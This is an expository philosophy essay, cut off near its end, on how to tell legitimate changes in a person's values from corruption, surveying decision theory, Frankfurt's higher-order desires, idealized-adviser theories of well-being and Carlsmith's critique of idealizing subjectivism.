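# When Values Change: Reflection, Self-Modification and the Line Between Legitimate Change and Corruption

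## What it means for a person's values to change

A person's values change when she comes to care about different things for their own sake. A value, in this sense, is something she would want even if it led to nothing further, such as friendship, music, the welfare of animals or obedience to God. Values shift over a lifetime through upbringing, argument, love, grief, drugs, religious conversion and technology. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, usually treat the agent's aims as fixed, and must work out what happens to their rules when those aims change. Philosophers who write on autonomy, or self-government, ask when a person's motives are really her own. Moral philosophers ask whether some values are better than others and what could make them better. All of them face the practical question of what separates changes that look legitimate, where the new values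 count as the person's own and deserve respect, from changes that look like corruption even when the changed person is delighted with the result.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

Most changes in what people want raise no such question. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and many rankings depend on beliefs about the facts. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), a short introduction to the topic for decision theorists, use the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Say that she wants to study for its own sake, and that she puts her chance of acceptance at 40 per cent. On an arbitrary scale, making the effort and getting in is worth 20 to her, making the effort and failing is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. Standard decision theory weights each outcome by its probability and adds up:

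0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2

Two is more than zero, so she applies. Suppose she then learns that the university has cut its intake and her real chance is 20 per cent. The sum becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and she now prefers not to apply. The new information has reversed her preference, although she wants the place exactly as much as before.

Suppose instead that the odds stay at 40 per cent but she loses interest in studying over the summer, so that a place is worth only 10 to her. The expected value of applying is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and again she does not apply. This is a fundamental value change, meaning a change in what a person cares about for its own sake that new factual beliefs alone do not explain. Since she does not apply in either version, an observer could not tell from her behaviour alone which kind of change had taken place. Behaviour can also change without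 any change in preferences; for example, a man who praises the regime at gunpoint may value exactly what he valued yesterday.

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental when no other preference, combined with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. If you keep asking someone why she wants something, she eventually runs out of reasons and says that she just does. One of their characters prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Her biographer might trace this to a second-hand children's book she loved when she was small, but that explains what caused the preference without giving a further aim that it serves.

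The distinction between causes and reasons matters because information can also *cause* a fundamental change. In another of their examples, an outgoing person receives a letter with news of a death and afterwards loses all taste for company. The news changed her without showing that parties were a poor means to something she wanted all along. So a change that comes after learning something is belief-driven only if the new preference follows from the old values combined with the new belief.

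Not everyone accepts that people's fundamental values change. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that basic tastes are stable and the same for everybody, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in circumstances and information. They modelled a heroin addict as someone with a constant taste for euphoria, which he uses heroin to produce. Each use makes heroin less effective at producing euphoria later, so he uses more. They explained fashion similarly, as a constant desire for social distinction that different clothes satisfy at different times.

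The fashion story is rather good, and a reminder to look for a belief-driven explanation before concluding that somebody's values have changed. It is much less convincing as a general theory. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug left all the basic ones unchanged. The same goes for growing up and for pregnancy. The method is also too easy, because a theorist can explain any change of taste by positing a deeper, constant taste that both the old and new ones served. Whether a man comes to love poetry or to hate it, the theorist can say he was after pleasure all along, so the theory doesn't help predict which will happen.

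The decision theorist Richard Bradley raises a different doubt. He observes that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what else one believes, and he suggests doing without fundamental preferences altogether. If he means only that tastes vary with circumstances, his point doesn't conflict with anything here. If he means that every preference rests on a further preference, then the chain of support must either go on forever, which is impossible in a finite brain, or loop back on itself. In such a loop, a person might prefer philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. Some philosophers tolerate these loops, but it seems more natural to say that the chain stops somewhere, and that where it stops can change.

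A person's values can change without the old ones disappearing. Someone who has always prized courage may come to prize compassion as well. Someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies may decide that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could instead have refined the idea differently, for instance by tolerating white lies, so it would be misleading to say that her earlier view already contained the later one.

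### Wanting to want

People also have attitudes towards their own wants. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an influential theory of the person on this fact, and course notes from Pomona College explain its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he does not want to act on the craving.

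The best-known character in the article is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he gives in, he does what he wants in one sense, yet he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with the wanton, who has the same craving but does not care which of his desires he acts on, and with the willing addict, who is equally addicted and delighted about it.

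A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. An obvious first test for a value change is therefore whether the person wanted to become someone with these preferences. The unwilling addict did not, so by his own second-order preferences his addiction counts as something that happened to him, whether or not anyone else disapproves of drugs.

The willing addict poses a problem for theories like Frankfurt's. On a strict reading of these theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself perfectly well, regardless of where her higher-order attitudes came from or how sensible they are. The Pomona College notes raise two questions for students about this: does it matter how a person's desires came to agree with each other, and why stop at the second order? If a first-order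 preference needs a second-order one to validate it, presumably the second-order preference needs validation too. An influence strong enough to create a craving might also be strong enough to create approval of it.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Take three people who do not care for jazz and end up loving it.

Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who adores the music. He sleeps through parts of it, which privately embarrasses him, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, and he could give up at any point. Gradually the music begins to sound different to him, and eventually he loves it as his friend does.

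Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. Its leaders use elaborate psychological techniques and psychoactive substances on members until they venerate jazz too. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting or two freely, but the leaders then deliberately exploit her psychological weak points, and she becomes less able to slow the process or leave.

Finley has no opinion about jazz. A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos a platform shows each user, starts showing Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and buys books on the subject. Unlike Daniel, Finley had never suspected that there was something there to discover. The company designed the system largely to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged Finley or broke down Finley's resistance, and plenty of people have found a lasting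 passion through something they happened to hear on the radio.

Most people will say that Daniel's change is fine and Elsa's is not, and will hesitate over Finley. All three end up caring about the same harmless thing, jazz, so an explanation of the difference can't rest on what they now value. One proposal is that the difference lies in self-determination, meaning how far each person steered the process and could have stopped it.

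### The missing neutral standpoint

Asking the person does not settle the matter, because her answer depends on when she is asked. A year ago, Elsa was bored by jazz and would have been appalled at what she was going to become. Now she is grateful to the cult and rather pities her former self for being deaf to the music. Both times, she judges by the values she has at that point. The central difficulty of the subject is that a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which she judges the change.

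Ordinary decisions, and not only cults, can change a person's preferences about their own preferences. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. In her terms, Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, but New Person approved of having them. She responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with "Who is asking?", and also asks who is answering and on whose behalf. His second-order preferences help to describe the case, but they cannot settle whether he chose rightly, because they changed too.

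Ordinary choices leave a person's values much as they were. In his 2021 Open for Debate blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. One weighs the chance of rain against how much one minds getting wet, and the walk barely changes how much one minds. By contrast, he cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to. Someone who can foresee this shift could judge the move by their present values or their future ones, and the two may support opposite decisions.

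Always siding with the later self is a mistake. She may know more because she has lived on both sides of the change, but the same is true of Elsa. Always siding with the earlier self would give a veto to the child who hates reading and to the bigot who has not yet met his neighbours. An outsider judges by her own values, which have a history too. Daniel's jazz-loving friend, for example, is hardly an impartial judge of whether Daniel improved.

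Still, this point can be overstated. Most changes leave most of a person's values intact, and the earlier and later selves can often agree on the basis of the values they still share. Both Elsas might agree, if asked in general terms, that it is wrong to drug people into a taste. This common basis is missing only when the change is deep enough to remove it. Unfortunately, those are the cases where we would most want a judge. A competent cult, for example, would make sure that the new Elsa did not object to its methods.

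### Three kinds of answer

Philosophers have looked for a way to judge changes in a person's values without simply adopting either the earlier or the later values. Their proposals fall roughly into three groups.

According to **substantive** answers, a change is legitimate if the new values are closer to what is worth caring about. Growing kinder is therefore an improvement and growing cruel is a corruption, whatever the person thinks. This approach gives firm verdicts when the new values are monstrous, but it needs an account of which values are good, and people with different values are likely to dispute that account. It also doesn't distinguish between Daniel and Elsa in the jazz cases, since they love the same music.

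**Hypothetical** answers depend on whether the person would endorse the new values under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts and reasoning well. Because the standard is the judgment of an idealized version of the person herself, it avoids imposing somebody else's idea of the good. It is less clear that this standard rules out Elsa's change. A fully informed Elsa might well love jazz, in which case the cult used vile means to give her a value she would have endorsed anyway. One also has to say whether to idealize Elsa as she was before the cult or as she was after it.

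**Procedural** answers depend on how the change came about. They handle the contrast between Daniel and Elsa best, and they require no view on the merits of jazz. But they must specify which processes are bad. Outside influence alone cannot make a process bad, because parents, teachers and culture heavily shape everyone's values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would have autonomy if it meant creating one's values out of nothing, and instead locates it in the capacity to assess one's values critically.

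Beyond that, philosophers agree on little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they broadly accept brainwashing and addiction as the standard threats to self-government but disagree about what exactly is wrong with them. Followers of Frankfurt look for conflict between a person's motives and her higher-order attitudes. Others object that the brainwashed person has stopped responding to the reasons for and against what she does. A third group asks whether she can still use her own reasoning to question and revise her attitudes. Still others hold that any motive undermines autonomy if events outside the person's control fully determine it. If such events also determined Daniel's love of jazz, these philosophers would have to find the same flaw in him that everyone finds in Elsa.

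These theories mostly concern whether a person governs herself when she acts, which is not quite the same as whether her values changed in an acceptable way. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise for autonomy. The three families of theories also overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides accounts of personal autonomy into procedural ones, which are neutral about what the person values, and substantive ones. But a theorist who asks whether someone responds to good reasons needs some view of which reasons are good, which makes the account partly substantive. And a theorist who asks whether Finley *could* have stopped watching, if Finley had stepped back and thought about it, is asking a hypothetical question about a process that nobody actually interrupted.

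## Defining true values by what a fully informed self would want

Accounts that define true values by what a fully informed self would want grew out of work on well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. Philosophers who doubt that goodness exists independently of anyone's attitudes have tried to define a person's good in terms of her own desires. But people often want things that do them no good. The usual remedy owes a lot to John Stuart Mill, as Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Mill held that one thing is better for someone than another if she would prefer it, moral considerations aside, were she fully acquainted with both.

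Every theory of this kind starts with an actual person, including her confusions. The theorist then applies an idealization, which means imagining that person with better information, reasoning or imagination. The improved version is her idealized self, and what it wants determines what is good for the actual person. When the idealization supplies every relevant fact, philosophers call the theory a full-information theory.

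*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how theories that define a person's good by her desires tend to idealize her more and more. In the simplest theory, something is good for her if she desires it. This fails if she wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the theorist adds full information about the thing and its consequences. She could have that information and fail to take it in, so he adds the ability to understand it. To choose between two films, she also needs to know what effect each would have on her, and in Shemmer's view only a person who has experienced them can know this. The theorist therefore adds experience of all the lives open to her, and finally instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends.

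By this stage the idealized self may have little in common with the original. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The idealized self longs to work on a hard problem, but this desire is very weak evidence about what would make the labourer's life go well.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

To get round this difficulty, Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats the idealized self as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, which people often cannot detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

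Railton now imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, and the answer is clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is doesn't matter here. He presumably doesn't want more information, for instance, because he already has all of it. On this account, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

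A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton thinks the best explanation of the difference is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better, even if only by luck. So a person's good can help explain how his life goes, which is some reason to think that it is real and that people can be wrong about it.

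Railton adds in a footnote that what is good for someone at a given time depends on the facts about him at that time, and he sets aside the issues that arise when interests change. Those issues are hard to set aside when the subject is value change. If the cult altered Elsa's psychology deeply enough, the theory could give two different accounts of her good, one correct before the cult changed her and the other correct afterward.

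### Brandt, Lewis and Smith

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. A man's aversion to dogs fails this test if it would fade once he had repeatedly and vividly called to mind how seldom they bite. Even a nasty desire passes if no amount of information would shift it.

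David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) defines valuing something as having a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel points out that this is a less demanding idealization than full information, because Lewis's ideal judge needs to imagine the options accurately but does not need to know every truth. Lewis's theory also gives grounds for questioning the willing addict's desire for the drug, which Frankfurt's theory did not. The addict wants to want the drug now, but might not after accurately imagining both a life of addiction and a life without it.

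Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) concerns reasons for action rather than well-being. Smith held that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Like Railton, he relies on an idealized adviser, but Smith's adviser must also have worked her desires into a coherent and unified set. He expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things. If they did, it would not matter whether one idealized Elsa before the cult or after it, but such agreement is a large assumption.

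### What the word "because" does

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives a general definition of idealizing subjectivism that sets these differences aside. On this view, something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if, and *because*, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization. The attitudes might be desires, judgments, commitments or plans, depending on the version.

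A realist about value could accept the definition if it left out the "because". Suppose that compassion is valuable whatever anybody thinks of it, and that full information includes this fact. Everyone's idealized self would then favour compassion, and the "if and only if" would hold. But the idealized selves would be *discovering* that compassion is valuable, whereas the subjectivist thinks it is valuable because they favour it. Carlsmith adds that the subjectivist can allow all idealized selves to agree, provided that their attitudes explain the value and not the reverse.

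Railton writes that Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, such as his dehydration, his existing tastes and the effects of various drinks. Lonnie-Plus would want him to have the fluids because they are in his interest, not the other way round. Railton compares this to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and judges that a uranium sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Her judgment matches the objective chance but does not create it. On Carlsmith's definition, then, Railton's theory is not strictly a form of idealizing subjectivism, because Lonnie-Plus's wants reflect Lonnie's interests rather than determine them. Still, there are endless facts about Lonnie's body and situation, and what makes some of them his *interests* seems to be their bearing on what he would want if he knew them, so hypothetical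 wants remain part of the theory.

### Which mistakes the theory can correct

All these views allow that a person can be wrong about what is good for her. Carlsmith lists eight ways this can happen, and four are enough to show how much they differ.

Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness, planted by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop wanting the puppy to be happy. He wants to make a conscious animal happy, and taking a robot to the park does not achieve that. He is mistaken about means, and learning the truth would correct the mistake without changing his values.

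Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money, given to the Against Malaria Foundation, could be expected to save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, or watched the donation save them, he would donate the money instead. He already has all the facts, though, and vividness only changes how much they move him. The piano could be made more vivid too, by letting him hear himself play it ten years from now. A theorist who says that the vivid picture of the lives saved should take priority needs a reason beyond the facts.

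Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Say that she holds a New York ticket and will pay $10 for any swap she prefers. She pays to swap New York for Los Angeles, then Los Angeles for San Francisco, then San Francisco for New York. She now has the ticket she started with and is $30 poorer. Reflection would show her that this is a poor way to get what she wants, so part of her error does concern means. It would not show her which preference to give up. Dropping any one of the three leaves a consistent ranking, with a different city on top each time:

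- Without Los Angeles over New York, the order is New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles.
- Without New York over San Francisco, it is San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York.
- Without San Francisco over Los Angeles, it is Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco.

Carlsmith stipulates that Francene would settle on the first. If so, the idealization has given her values she did not have before.

Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people will want the theory to favor the wish. But a man whose upbringing has left him ashamed of loving other men may also wish he could stop, and a rule that always favors the second-order preference would count his love as the mistake. Perhaps he would lose the shame if he were fully informed, but that is a prediction about his psychology, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

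So idealization straightforwardly corrects a mistake about means only in Alfred's case. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism gets some of its appeal from cases like his, and this seems right. Lonnie's case is similar, since he already wants to feel better and is wrong about what milk will do. Turning a person's conflicting values into a coherent set is more ambitious, and there the choice of idealization partly decides what the values will be.

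### One mind for every life

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published an article questioning whether anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Velleman argued against Brandt that "vivid exposure to the facts" does not pick out a single process, because the same facts can be presented as statistics, photographs or a story, and a person may respond differently to each. The other objections concern experience. If the idealized self must know what each possible life would be like from the inside, every way of getting that knowledge has problems.

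If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her memories of earlier lives can change how she experiences later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A person could have her first kiss in many different ways, but after experiencing one of them, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. The same goes for a sheltered life, or any life whose character depends on what the person living it does not know.

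Suppose instead that she forgets each life before the next begins. Each first kiss is then a real first, but she cannot compare one life with the others while she is living it. If she judges at the end of each life, her judgments may conflict, and there is no basis for choosing among them. If all the memories come back at the end, she judges the lives from a standpoint she had in none of them. She may remember the consolations of a devout life, but as someone who has also spent decades as a contented atheist.

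According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati argues that some choices are also choices about what sort of person to be. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change one's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

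Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. That is fair, but it leaves a problem for a theorist who defines a person's good by what the adviser would want. If we cannot say what she would be like, it is unclear what fixes her preferences. Railton suggested that we know fairly well how a person's desires would alter with a limited change in belief, and that a long series of such changes might lead to the idealized self. He admitted that it was "a big 'if'" whether the order of the changes would matter. It sometimes seems to, since a person who has already kissed someone can no longer experience a first kiss.

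The objection succeeds against theories that rely on a single judge who has experienced everything, but more modest informed-preference theories largely survive it. Norlin notes that it is aimed at theories that require knowledge of *everything* about one's options, and that a theorist could settle for everything the person is capable of knowing. A theorist can also accept that some lives have no determinate ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. In a later postscript to his 1994 article, Sobel himself was no longer sure that subjectivists need to fit so much into one mind. However, a partly informed self always has something left to learn, and what she learns next might change her mind, so the theorist has to explain why her verdict counts at that point and not later.

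### Whose side is the adviser on?

In her other argument, Rosati grants that the adviser could exist but questions why anyone should listen to her. In an example from Norlin's review, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must be able to empathize with them. The woman lacks this empathy, so she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who is obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

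We often defer to better-informed people, as Sobel points out in a different context. Someone new in town asks the locals where to eat, and it would be odd for her to refuse their advice because the desires it might give her were alien to her. But she asks locals whose tastes she expects to be like her own, while Rosati worries about an adviser whose tastes have changed in the process of becoming informed.

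Shemmer also asks what standard the idealized self uses when advising the actual self. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of malice before concluding that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring him to be benevolent would rule out malice but make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at his well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Railton's wording helps a little, because Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, and most people are reasonably kind to themselves. But Railton concedes that the idealized self may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has acquired.

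One of Shemmer's examples resembles the cult case. While becoming informed, the idealized self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and he now wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer would restrict the idealized self to advice that the actual self could reasonably accept, at least in principle, perhaps through someone he has good reason to trust. Shemmer then argues that well-being defined this way no longer matches what most people mean by the word. The conversion example is the most damaging objection so far to using the theory as a test of value change. The idealized self's values have changed too, and if the facts did not force that change, we need to know whether it was legitimate before we rely on his judgment.

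### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), argued that subjectivists have no justification for idealizing. As Sobel presents the argument, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they are supposed to track an independent truth about value, but subjectivists deny that there is one. Enoch concludes that they must either stick with actual desires, which give absurd results, or idealize and explain why.

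Enoch considers some reasons these theorists might give for idealizing. One is that it gives more plausible verdicts, but he replies that many theories could fit our verdicts, so a theory needs some further rationale. Another is that people who wonder what is good for them already do something similar when they try to learn more and to imagine the options better. Enoch answers that they do this because they implicitly believe in independent values. He allows that a theorist who openly sets out to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a stronger position. Sobel observes that this exempts quite a few of the theorists in question, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis.

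Sobel replies that the idealization does aim at an independent fact, which is what the option would be like. For example, a woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense, she wants a marriage that isn't available. Giving her accurate information ensures that what she wants is the option as it really is, and a subjectivist can care about that without believing in independent values.

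He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure there is no toothpaste left on her tongue. They can even run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers the result towards a particular flavour. Each precaution makes sense even though the test doesn't depend on any fact about which flavour she *ought* to prefer.

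This is a good answer to Enoch's claim that subjectivists can have no reason to idealize. It fully covers Alfred and the unhappy bride, and also Denny if a faint picture of the dying children counts as an inaccurate one. But Francene and Harriet may know exactly what their options are like, so a theorist who wants idealization to break Francene's cycle or exclude Harriet's sadism needs another rationale. Dorsey, in a talk on an argument he published in 2017, says that both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The contrast between Alfred and Harriet suggests that he is right at least about the variety of roles, and that one justification is unlikely to serve for all of them. Sobel did not persuade Enoch, who replied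 in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's defence also depends on the experiences that he had earlier argued no single person could combine. He accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot accurately forecast the options. It can do so for ice cream, but the forecast is harder when Elsa has not yet joined the cult and the question is whether a life of venerating jazz would be good for her. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes with approval, wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual", so Elsa's idealized self has to know how it feels to venerate jazz. It is hard to see how she could know this without coming to venerate it, at least for a while. If the feeling stays with her, the idealization has changed her as the cult did, though by more acceptable means. If it fades, she is again judging the life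 as someone who finds jazz boring.

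## Choosing which process of reflection to trust

Elsa's idealized self might approve of the cult after six months of venerating jazz but condemn it after six months of reading about cults. So "what Elsa would want on reflection" means nothing until someone specifies what she reads and in what order, which experiences she has, how long she reflects, and which of her present attitudes she may give up.

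*On the limits of idealized values* explains why an idealizing subjectivist can't give the instruction to improve Elsa's information and reasoning but leave her values alone. Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers wrote the goal of maximizing paperclips into one slot in its code. An engineer could make Clippy much cleverer and check afterwards that the slot still held the same goal. But nobody would need to idealize Clippy to find out what it valued, because they could read the slot. People have no such slot, only a mix of desires, principles, habits and intuitions that the idealization has to turn into a definite set of values. A theorist who defines Elsa's values as whatever comes out of this process cannot also require the process to preserve them. A subjectivist also cannot require it to reach some independently right answer.

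He still has to exclude some processes, because blows to the head and brainwashing also turn one set of attitudes into another.

### The novel, the machine and the galaxy-sized brain

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and she doesn't normally avoid books. If her idealization includes reading it, her idealized self is an egoist who thinks the novel showed her a better way to live. If it doesn't, her idealized self may well remain an altruist who regards the novel as a kind of brainwashing.

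Carlsmith also describes machines that produce such bliss that regular users come to see using them as the highest good. The machines affect the brain much as travel, good food and romantic love do, only more strongly. Someone who now puts other things ahead of pleasure knows that she would change her mind after using one. She might be acquiring an addiction that she welcomes or finding out how good the experience really is.

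One test, which Carlsmith developed in discussion with Carl Shulman, is whether the process would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who can talk people into anything is a dubious source of values. Elsa's cult looks bad on this test, since its leaders could presumably have taught her to venerate something else. But so does people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town had they grown up there. The novel may work only because of its content, in which case it passes. So the test counts against some attachments that seem fine, and it may also pass some bad influences.

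The hardest of Carlsmith's cases comes from taking "full information" literally. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human concept covers. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is "no". The present Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but he can't infer from this whether the enhancement reveals something precious or produces an alien who started out as him.

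Carlsmith considers three ways to say which processes deserve trust. The answer could be independent of the person's attitudes, or it could depend on her actual attitudes or on her idealized ones.

### Full information leaves the conflicts in place

If the specification ignores the person's attitudes, full information is the best candidate. It prevents mistakes about means, like Alfred's about his robot puppy. The deeper rationale is that if no facts about value exist independently of anyone's attitudes, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn, and so has no reason to put off deciding.

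But she still has to decide most of the problem herself. Carlsmith argues that followers of David Hume, who think facts can't settle what people should want for its own sake, should never have expected more facts to help with this. His character Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Like Francene with her holidays, he has to give something up, and more information about suits, ponds and charities may not help him decide what.

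Giovanni could look for a reflective equilibrium, the stable state that people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit. But he could make the adjustments in many ways. He may conclude that buying the suit is wrong if he gives great weight to simple principles, or that distance matters after all if he gives more weight to common sense. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that people should use whatever balance works in subjects where they can check the answers, such as physics. Carlsmith asks why they should. A preference for simple theories may serve physicists well because the truth about the physical world is often simple, but the subjectivist doesn't believe in an independent truth about value that could be simple or complicated.

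The same difficulty affects other additions to the process. A theorist may want the idealized self to be empathetic and calm, but anger at injustice might deserve weight, and empathy will tend to favour some values over others. Some theorists imagine many copies of the person debating, betting and voting until they settle her values. This requires rules for the debate and the vote, and different rules will favour different sides of her.

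Carlsmith has a vaguer doubt about how large the leap is from the original creature to its idealized version. Hardly anyone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would think to consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. Anyone who would consult galaxy Joe about a human life should be able to say why humans are different. The example suggests that some connection with the original creature's outlook matters, as well as how much the idealized version knows.

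### Letting the person choose the process

The natural way to restore this connection is to let the person's actual attitudes determine the process of reflection. If she trusts her calm judgments more than her angry ones, her idealized self will be calm. If she would never use a bliss machine to find out what matters, her idealized self won't have used one.

People can be as confused about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Someone may be drawn both to rigorous argument and to trusting her feelings. She can't decide between them by using the best method of reflection, because she doesn't know which method is best, just as a club that disagrees about voting systems can't settle the matter by voting under the best system. Most people have no explicit plan for working out their values. Carlsmith worries that a person's choice of method might vary with the weather, her breakfast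 or the last book she read, and that her view of which choice best represented her might vary too.

She could also choose badly. Suppose she endorses a method and then discovers that it would lead her to stop caring about her friends. She might accept the result or take it as a reason to distrust the method. If she must defer to her present views about method, she can't distrust it for that reason. The problem is worse for someone whose preferred method is to fix his beliefs early and avoid anything that might upset them. He would end up in lock-in, a state in which he can no longer revise his values, possibly because of a false belief. Most of us would want to tell him that he wouldn't choose that method if he thought about it more.

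### Why almost any process can approve of itself

That reply is circular because it uses his *idealized* attitudes to choose the process. If the right idealization is the one he would choose if he were idealized, we need to know which idealization is right before we can work out what he would choose.

A theorist could try to break the circle by requiring only that anyone who had gone through a process would endorse having done so. This test excludes far too little, and Carlsmith's verdict is that "self-ratification is too cheap". The egoist novel passes, since its readers are glad they read it, and so do the bliss machine and the cult. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably get him to describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. By the standard of a person's new values, the process that gave them to her did her a great service.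 A few processes would fail, such as a fraud that taught its victims to care above all about honesty.

Carlsmith also looks for a middle way that begins with the person's actual attitudes and adds checks. For example, ten copies of her might think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about them for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. In practice one stops when more checking isn't worth the trouble, but that is no reason to *define* her values by the verdict at that point. Theories that rely on a partly informed self have the same problem.

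### Small steps, rough agreement and choice

In a reply to the essay, a reader, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accepts that idealization fails as a definition of value but defends it as a practical guide. The reader argues that people are often in a poor position to reflect, for instance because they are competing with each other or trying to avert a catastrophe. But they can make one small improvement they already trust, let their slightly improved selves choose the next, and so on, without having to describe the ideal process in advance.

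This rule is better than self-approval because the person must approve each change before it affects her. The altruist would presumably refuse to start with the novel. She might agree to spend a quiet month with friends and a good library, and then decide whether she could read the novel safely. But the rule also gives her earlier self a veto, and a bigot could use the same veto to protect his bigotry. And even if she approved each step in a long series, she might not approve of where it ended.

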